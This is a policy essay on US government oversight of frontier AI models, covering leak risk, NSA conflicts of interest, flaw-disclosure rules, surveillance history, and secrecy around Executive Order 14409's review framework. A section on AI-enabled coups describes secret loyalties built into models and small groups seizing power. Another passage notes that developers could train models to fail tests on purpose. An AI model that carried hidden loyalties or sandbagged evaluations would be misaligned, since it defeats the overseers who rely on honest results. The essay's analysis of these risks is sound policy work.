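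RAND has since extended the scale to research know-how, which it says is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An agency can avoid holding the weights, but its staff need to read documents and remember what they say.

### How much risk does one more holder add?

Simple arithmetic helps in assessing the common argument that one more organisation adds little to the risk of a leak when many already share a secret. Suppose *n* organisations hold the secret, each has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and the leaks are independent. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

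In this hypothetical example, each company has a 0.2% chance of a leak per year, and a less careful government agency has a 2% chance.

| Companies holding the secret | Risk without the agency | Risk with the agency | Added risk (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 18.1% | 19.8% | 1.6 points |

The agency adds nearly the same number of percentage points to the risk of a leak whether there are three companies or a hundred. The increase equals the chance that the agency leaks and no company does, which is 2% multiplied by the chance that all the companies keep the secret. The relative increase varies much more. With three companies, the agency makes a leak more than four times as likely, while with a hundred it raises the risk by only about a tenth. That difference seems to support the argument, but anyone who has to bear the harm of a leak should care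 more about the increase in percentage points than about the ratio.

The size of the group matters more if the agency also helps the companies with their security. With a hundred companies, the agency would make up for its own 2% yearly risk by cutting each company's risk by about a tenth, from 0.2% to just under 0.18%. With three companies, it couldn't do so even if its advice made them all perfectly secure, because its own 2% would still be more than the combined 0.6% they started with.

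But real leaks are not independent. A flaw in software that every holder uses could expose all of them at once. In the extreme case where the hundred companies leak only together, the chance of a leak among them is 0.2% instead of 18.1%, and the agency is again by far the biggest risk. One holder's leak can also cause another's, as when information taken from Mercor helped outsiders find Mythos Preview. The formula also leaves out any increase in the developer's own chance of a leak from giving the agency access, which would occur if a thief could get from the agency's network into the developer's.

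The formula also treats every leak as equally bad, although a stolen login does far less harm than stolen weights. A stolen login can still do harm, because a rival can use it to collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Senior Trump administration officials have called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw at OpenAI that could have made such copying cheaper. But a copy made this way takes work and may be worse than the original.

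This difference affects which row of the table applies. Dozens of organisations had logins for Mythos Preview, so giving an agency a login would be closer to the second row, and the developer could revoke its access. Very few organisations ever hold a frontier model's weights, so giving an agency its own copy would be closer to the first row. Unless the agency's security was about as good as the developer's, its copy would probably become the most likely way for the weights to leak.

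## Could a government misuse what it learns?

A government agency can keep a company's secrets and still use them for purposes the company did not intend. The risk is greatest when the officials who assess a model's dangerous abilities work for an organisation that could use those abilities, as they do at the NSA in the United States.

### The NSA's two jobs

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign computer systems and protects the American government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409 also made its director responsible for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models", the government's label for models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the head of the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, but makes the final decision. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced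 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that get it ahead of the public.

In practice the agency seems to do more than this. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The article did not name the models or its sources.

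VandeHei described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, and its hackers are well placed to judge whether a model can break into networks. But people have worried for years about one agency handling both spying and defense. In December 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA did roughly the opposite and merged its defensive and spying operations. It has had a separate cybersecurity directorate since 2019, but under the same director who oversees its spying.

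An overseer would consider a model dangerous if it could find flaws in a foreign ministry's software, but the same ability is useful for spying. The director could rate such a model honestly and still be tempted to extend the period in which few others can use it, because the NSA's targets can't use the model during that time to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Testing a model's hacking ability also requires officials to have a version that can hack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 assessment in which CAISI and the British institute compared a Chinese model with leading closed ones. The models had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. With safeguards disabled, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, on about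 20 of the flaws. These flaws were already known, but an official with the same access could ask a model to look for new ones.

The executive order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model, so an agreement could ban its use in spying. But the order doesn't require the NSA to keep its testers apart from its hackers. There appears to be no confirmed public case of the agency using test access for an attack, though such an attack would almost certainly be classified.

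### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

The US government has a procedure for resolving this conflict when it learns of a software flaw. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret so that spies, soldiers or the police can exploit it. The government created the process in 2010 and acknowledged it publicly only in 2014.

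Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps in the original charter:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the software's maker sends a description to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work, whether that is attack or defence.
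4. If they can't agree, a review board of agency representatives votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to disclose it. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders each year, or within a business day if it learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw.

The board can also take intermediate steps, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it. A 2017 revision of the charter put more weight on the public's security. According to the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Threatpost reported that Ari Schwartz, a former Obama administration official, called the revision a major improvement.

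The NSA runs the secretariat, which prepares the board's agendas, manages the flow of information and keeps the records, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). This role doesn't let the NSA decide cases alone, but the agency is an odd choice for it because it wants to keep flaws for its own use.

The published figures are limited. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The appendix does not report how many flaws agencies kept secret. The intelligence agencies don't track how many of the disclosed flaws the makers repaired.

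Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The board disclosed 29 new submissions in 2023, so if that rate applied, it kept only about three. But it also released ten flaws that it had previously kept, so it must have built up a stock over several years, and outsiders can't tell how large it is. A high disclosure rate also wouldn't be very reassuring if the few flaws that agencies kept were the most dangerous, as EternalBlue was.

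Critics also object that the process is easy to avoid or change. It exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a similar understanding. Michael Daniel, who advised Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 the agencies didn't follow the process properly, and that only the NSA was reviewing flaws, which it did internally. Only the duty to report to Congress is set by law, and a critic quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) warned that any administration could change the rest "with the stroke of a pen". Jason Healey, a former government cyber strategist, worried that the Trump administration would make secrecy the default.

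AI makes these gaps more important. A board that discusses and votes on individual flaws may have coped with a few dozen a year, but Anthropic has reported that one of its models found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The executive order set up a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to check flaws found with AI and coordinate repairs. The order doesn't mention the VEP. It also promises developers non-disclosure terms, and a lawyer could argue that these place a flaw under the exemption. The government could settle this by announcing that flaws found during AI oversight always go through the VEP, or better, that agencies may never keep them.

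The developer usually knows about these flaws too. The NSA can keep quiet for years about a flaw its own staff found, but a developer that reported a flaw can object or warn the software's maker itself. This is a real check on the government, unless the developer has agreed to let officials influence what it publishes.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A discovery by two AI companies is now testing how the US government handles such knowledge. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's newer "post-quantum"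 standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They told both the NSA and CAISI. VandeHei reported that the secret had been kept for months, since private conversations in the summer, and that Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent.

On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA announced in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They still have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods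 and the exact dates of discovery.

Secrecy protects people here because replacing encryption across the internet takes years, while an attacker with the method for breaking it could start at once. As of June, the government had given its agencies until 2035 to finish the change, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. The government could not have helped coordinate any of this without early notice.

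But early notice also tempts the NSA, because the agency breaks codes as well as making them. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and store them until they find a way to decrypt them. The NSA warned that adversaries are doing this, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that American intelligence agencies do it too. A new weakness could let the NSA read messages it has already stored, which no later upgrade can protect. The agency would also benefit each month that its targets kept using the old encryption.

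Silence about the new weaknesses might also have been less risky for the NSA than for ordinary internet users. The agency told operators to remove several widely used encryption methods, none of which it had approved for national security systems. It didn't say that these methods were the ones with the new weaknesses, but if they are, its most important networks were already supposed to be free of them.

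The little we know about the NSA's conduct is encouraging. According to VandeHei, it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which would be unlikely if it planned to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible. However, the administration also asked the companies to pause this line of research, reportedly because it feared China might steal the work. That fear is reasonable, but a pause by the companies would leave the NSA's own codebreakers free to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

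Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also undercuts the case for keeping them secret. Agencies that withhold a flaw are betting that nobody else will find it. If two American companies found such flaws within months of each other, a Chinese laboratory might soon do the same.

Most of the early reaction concerned how serious the problem was. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic software developer, called the NSA's statement "not business as usual", according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply. An American official said that "people don't need to hoard food", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world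 is not ending*.

Part of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published a different finding, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, two days before the government's warning. Anthropic had shown it to outside cryptographers as well as the government, so independent experts could check the work, and they said the attack wasn't practical. They can't check the weaknesses that the companies are keeping secret. Showing the details to a few trusted cryptographers outside the government would let someone other than the NSA judge how long the secrecy should last.

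### Dual_EC_DRBG and trust in NIST

The NSA's advice to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards is probably sound, but some cryptographers have reason to be wary of it. In 2006 NIST published a standard that very likely contained an NSA back door.

The standard included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on such numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. The method used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step, it multiplied a secret number *s* by *P* to get its next secret number, and by *Q* to get its output.

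Anyone who knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ* could multiply the output point *sQ* by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *sP*. This is the generator's next secret number, so they could predict everything that followed. The generator dropped 16 bits of each output, but this left only 65,536 possibilities to try. Working out *d* from the two points is practically impossible, but whoever chose them could have known it from the start, and the points came from the NSA.

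Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in August 2007 that this back door was possible, but they couldn't show that anyone had the key. NIST kept the standard for another six years. In September 2013, The New York Times reported that internal NSA memos leaked by Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

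A back door can also help people other than its builder. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own *Q*, and outside researchers discovered that intruders had replaced this point with another, apparently to read the traffic themselves.

NIST advised people to stop using the method within days of the 2013 reports and later removed it from the standard. In 2014 an outside panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and feel free to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST published new principles for developing standards, including transparency and openness, and invited researchers worldwide to propose post-quantum methods and try to break one another's designs. It published the first resulting standards in 2024. This public scrutiny makes it much harder to hide a back door in the standards, though it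 can't rule one out.

CAISI is part of NIST, so this history affects it too. NIST seems to have been careless and too trusting rather than malicious, but the NSA used NIST's reputation to spread a weakness in encryption. CAISI also works with national security agencies, and it would struggle to copy NIST's main reform of opening encryption methods to public review, because it can't publish classified hacking tests for outside researchers to examine.

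### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how officials can collect information for one purpose and use it for another. It lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, including messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The FBI gets some of the data and can search it for an American's name or email address, usually without a warrant.

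The rules allowed a search only if it was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. FBI staff broke this rule more than 278,000 times, according to a 2022 opinion by the court that supervises the programme. They looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers found the improper searches by auditing the FBI's records and reported them to the court. The government published a redacted version of the opinion in May 2023.

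Starting in 2021, the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default. The number of searches then fell sharply. ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* notes that the director of national intelligence has published surveillance statistics every year since 2014. The table shows the FBI figures from these annual reports. The figures count distinct search terms about Americans, whether or not the searches were proper.

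| Year to the end of November | FBI search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

More than half of the 2021 figure came from an effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers, so it is less alarming than it looks. The later fall is still very large. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found no reason to believe that widespread improper searching was continuing, but also described a filtering tool whose use the FBI had not counted as searches, so the 2024 figure may be too low.

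In April 2024 Congress put many of the new restrictions into law. It banned searches intended only to find evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions, and required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American. An amendment that would have required a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress extended Section 702 for only two years, to April 2026, so it would have to revisit the programme.

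The public learned about the FBI's Section 702 searches late, but through official channels, because the searches left records that officials outside the FBI had a duty to read and report on to a court. Nobody had a similar duty to check the NSA's work on encryption standards, so confirmation about Dual_EC_DRBG depended on a leaker.

The arrangements for AI look more like those for encryption. Executive Order 14409 does not require the government to record what officials do with a model, allow outside audits or publish statistics. Agencies may do some of this voluntarily or under other rules. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can record every prompt, so the company may have the most practical check on misuse.

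### Could oversight help someone seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a much worse kind of misuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, they argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take control of a country. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers to enforce orders and officials to run the state. Some coups have failed because these people refused. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

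The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader instead of the law. A developer might build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later uses widely. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The argument depends on AI becoming able to replace most of the people a ruler needs, including those who use force. AI systems can already hack into networks but can't patrol a city. The argument also depends on a few people getting well ahead of everyone else. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen quickly if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a large one. If rivals stay only a few months behind, exclusive access is much less of a threat.

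Oversight could reduce the danger of secret loyalties, because a company can't be trusted to report a loyalty that its own leaders put in a model. To find one, testers would need to examine the model's training and inner workings, but CAISI's agreements focus on abilities such as hacking. A government tester would also have little reason to expose a loyalty to the government.

Government testing before release could either reduce or prolong exclusive access to a model. The company is no longer the only organisation that knows what the model can do, and the government has time to prepare. But if officials then delay the release, the public, Congress and the courts go longer without a model that the company and a few people in the executive branch can use. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether a long delay was meant to ensure safety or to keep an advantage.

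Ordinary testing does little to protect against AI systems that are openly loyal to a government, since that government would be buying and using them. A company's refusal to supply such systems may be a better safeguard, as when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. An overseer that could punish these refusals would make misuse more likely.

The effect of oversight probably depends on who oversees the overseers. An agency that reports only to the president protects the country less well from the president than from a company's executives. Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading access to powerful AI among several institutions and building systems that refuse to help with a coup. In a study of how to run a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with binding powers from Congress, protected ways for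 staff to dissent, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. These ideas would also suit a testing agency, but they would increase the risk of leaks because more people would know its secrets.

### Laws, courts and inspectors

Defenders of state oversight can point to laws against the worst abuses, but these laws protect people less from official operations than from rogue employees. The Constitution protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and an official who used a test model to spy on a neighbour would be committing a crime. The executive order tells prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main anti-hacking law it lists exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. Foreigners abroad have little protection under American law.

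Courts can stop abuses, but this often takes many years and requires someone who knows that officials have targeted them. Agron Hasbajrami, arrested in 2011 on terrorism charges, learned only after pleading guilty that the government had used Section 702 data. In December 2024, more than 13 years after his arrest, a federal judge ruled that some of the searches in the case had violated the Constitution. Anyone harmed by the misuse of a pre-release model would have to rely on other laws, because the executive order creates no rights that a court can enforce against the government.

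Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can see classified records without waiting for a victim to sue. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported to the Senate 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, some of them to spy on partners or former partners. These cases show that the system can catch individual staff, but it is less reliable against a president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

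The fall in FBI searches suggests that these checks can change an agency's behaviour. They worked there because staff had to leave records and someone independent had access to them. A law on AI oversight could copy both features without creating a new court.

### Are companies any safer?

Keeping the government out would leave many of the same dangers inside AI companies. A developer has a model before any official does, often by months, and its staff may be able to use it without safeguards. Executives could use it to hack rivals or, in the extreme case Davidson and colleagues describe, to seize power. An employee could also misuse it on someone else's behalf. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he passed on information about users who had criticised its government.

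A company has no police force, army or power to imprison people, so it has fewer ways than a government to use what it knows to control the public. But Congress doesn't confirm its executives, and no inspector general reads their messages. Government access therefore adds a danger of abuse by the government while reducing the danger of abuse by the company. If the two watch each other, each has a reasonable chance of exposing the other's abuses.

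That protection fails if the government and the company cooperate in the abuse. A president and a chief executive who both wanted to misuse a model would have little reason to report each other, and the NSA's payment to RSA is an uncomfortable precedent for private deals between an intelligence agency and a technology company. To catch this, someone outside both organisations, such as a congressional committee or an independent assessor, would need to see how officials were using the model.

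## What happens when the rules of oversight are themselves secret?

Outsiders can't judge whether officials are misusing a model unless they know what the officials are supposed to do with it. In the summer of 2026, the US government wrote detailed rules for reviewing frontier models and went through them with a group of AI companies. It has refused to publish them. The public can read the executive order that created the system, but little else about how it works.

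### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign a stricter version in May, which would have made developers submit models for review 90 days before release. He cancelled that signing on 21 May over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*.

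The final text, printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to build two things, one of which was a classified benchmark. It consists of the hacking tests and threshold that the NSA's director uses to identify covered frontier models. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only hacking, while CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons.

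The other was a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model;
2. give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it;
3. work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

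Trusted partners are meant to help protect critical infrastructure. The order separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gives no criteria for choosing one hospital or bank over another.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements could protect a developer against both leaks and misuse, but the order leaves their content to the framework. The government won't publish the framework, so people without access to it can't tell how strong the protection is.

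The order also includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this clause ruled out an "FDA for AI", while the same section set up the measuring tools that a mandatory system would need. Just Security pointed out that, even without the clause, the administration would have needed a statute to impose licensing lawfully, and the order doesn't invoke one.

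Some critics think the government is licensing models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order has no penalty for developers that decline to take part. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 the same month at the government's request. A developer might reasonably worry about refusing.

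Developers that do take part may also be unsure what to expect, because the order doesn't specify what officials should do if they conclude that a model is dangerous, or how a developer can challenge the NSA director's decision.

### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times). The assessments had been the public's main official source of information about how American models perform in government tests. The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

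The Journal's unnamed sources described a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had been urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross, but her reply didn't explain the halt.

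Officials might have wanted a pause to keep CAISI from publishing results that the new classified benchmark was about to cover. But they finished the framework by August, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Some results reached the public in the meantime, including the July comparison of a Chinese model with closed models that CAISI carried out with the British institute.

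### GOLD EAGLE

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order had called for. Taking part is voluntary, and the Treasury's statements suggest an early focus on banks and other financial firms, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes that the White House didn't name the companies involved, publish the terms on which they take part or identify the programme's legal basis. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those terms stop agencies from keeping a flaw secret so their own hackers can use it.

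GOLD EAGLE also relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes a senior official acknowledging that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend them to 11 December. Congress was therefore deciding whether to extend the legal protections of a programme whose terms were still unpublished.

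### What has leaked about the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that officials had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. When Axios asked about the contents, an official replied that just because things were unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

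The next day, White House staff went through the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. The news site Semafor reported that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

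Some of the contents soon leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework requires secure storage for models under review and detailed logs of who gets access to them. It also limits which employees can use a model during the 30 days. Axios didn't specify whose employees, but Protect Democracy's lawyers took it to mean the company's.

Some of this would reassure people who worry about misuse, because the executive order itself doesn't require any logs. But a record of what people asked a model to do is much more useful than a list of who opened it, and the leaks don't show whether the framework also requires such a record. If it does, the government is keeping secret one of the better reasons to trust it.

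The framework reportedly applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A day after that leak, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them. If it did, most people who build or use open models might not hear about the change.

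### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian, opposes the administration in this case. Its filings are advocacy, but they quote official replies and give dates.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical FOIA requests to four agencies: the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and science office (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had acted against Anthropic. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), it asked for the text of the framework and the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE. It also asked which companies were involved or under consideration for each programme, and what legal authority the government was relying on for each. It wanted a fast reply because officials were already applying the rules to new models.

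ONCD answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". That may have been true, as a quarterly report from the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests, though the office had processed 110 that quarter and received only 13 new ones. OSTP asked Protect Democracy to resend the request by another route. The other two agencies didn't reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

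Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records' release by the end of the month. It wanted what it called "the unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", meaning the framework's text, the terms, the participants and how officials decide who gets access. It told the court that it wasn't seeking the classified tests or the threshold for coverage.

The first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who published some of the pages, found little beyond the fact that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the first of these pages.

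On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four items: the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. But on 30 October ONCD, writing for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that ONCD did so despite a September agreement. The table uses the government's index of the records, as described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

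| What ONCD withheld | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The earliest message on this list about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework. So officials were deciding who could use a covered model before they had finished the rules for those decisions. They might have been following a draft, or making up the procedure as they went along.

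The index doesn't list any GOLD EAGLE terms, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have searched too narrowly.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withheld records by 6 November, and none appears to have become public since.

### What the exemptions mean

FOIA's Exemption 1 covers information properly classified to protect national security. ONCD wrote that releasing the records could cause "grave damage", and judges usually give officials a lot of leeway on such claims. But the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, and in August the White House official talked about the framework as if it were unclassified, though the official may have spoken imprecisely. Agencies can also classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions, and the court could ask whether that happened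 here.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. ONCD cited the 2015 information-sharing law that GOLD EAGLE relies on, which protects cyber-threat information that companies give the government. That law might cover parts of the messages about trusted partners, but it is harder to see how it covers procedures that the government wrote itself.

ONCD claimed Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, only for the messages. It explained that officials had chosen the trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies had submitted in confidence. If so, the companies have good reason to keep the names from their rivals. The explanation also suggests that a bank or hospital may have little chance of becoming a trusted partner unless it is already a customer of the AI company.

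Exemption 5 protects the government's internal discussions. ONCD relied on three versions of it, which cover communications with the president, advice from officials before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The last two fit the draft order fairly well, since it is a draft and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers about legal authority. They fit the framework badly, because officials had finished it and reviewed it with outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege".

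The claim about presidential communications may be the hardest to defeat. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that courts treat it as stronger than the other two. In a separate case this autumn over a secret legal memo on boat strikes, a judge rejected the other two claims but was still considering the presidential one.

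Even if an exemption applies, an agency has to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. ONCD maintained that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. In October a judge in the same federal court ruled on records describing AI models that the tax authority uses to choose audits. The judge agreed that the agency could protect the records, but found that it hadn't explained in enough detail why it couldn't release any portion of them, according to FOIA Advisor. It would be surprising if a seven-page procedure contained nothing that officials could safely release.

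### Which secrets are worth keeping?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer that had them could train a model to answer them without making it better at hacking in general, or to fail them on purpose. The questions might also contain attack methods that would help criminals. The White House is right to argue, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports, that parts of the evaluation must stay secret.

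Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to judge, because a developer that knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it and avoid the review. But Axios reported that officials will share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", and developers have the most reason to game it. Developers can also decline the review, since it is voluntary. Gaming is therefore a serious danger mainly if companies feel that they can't decline, which would undercut the administration's description of the system as voluntary.

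A foreign government might still learn something from the exact score. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would sometimes be wrong, but companies could plan around it.

Security is another reason to withhold the names of trusted partners, besides the companies' interest in protecting their customer lists. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview partly through a contractor, and a public list of partners would help the next group choose targets. That doesn't justify hiding how officials choose partners, because they could publish the criteria, and perhaps the number of partners in each industry, without identifying anyone's customers.

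The reasons for keeping the procedure itself secret are weaker. The Daily Signal reported that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving. Some procedural details deserve protection. The location where the government stores unreleased models, for example, could be as useful to a thief as OPM's stolen manuals. Officials could black out those passages. They could also date the rules and publish a new version whenever they changed them, as companies do with their safety policies.

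Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, made roughly the right distinction when he told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

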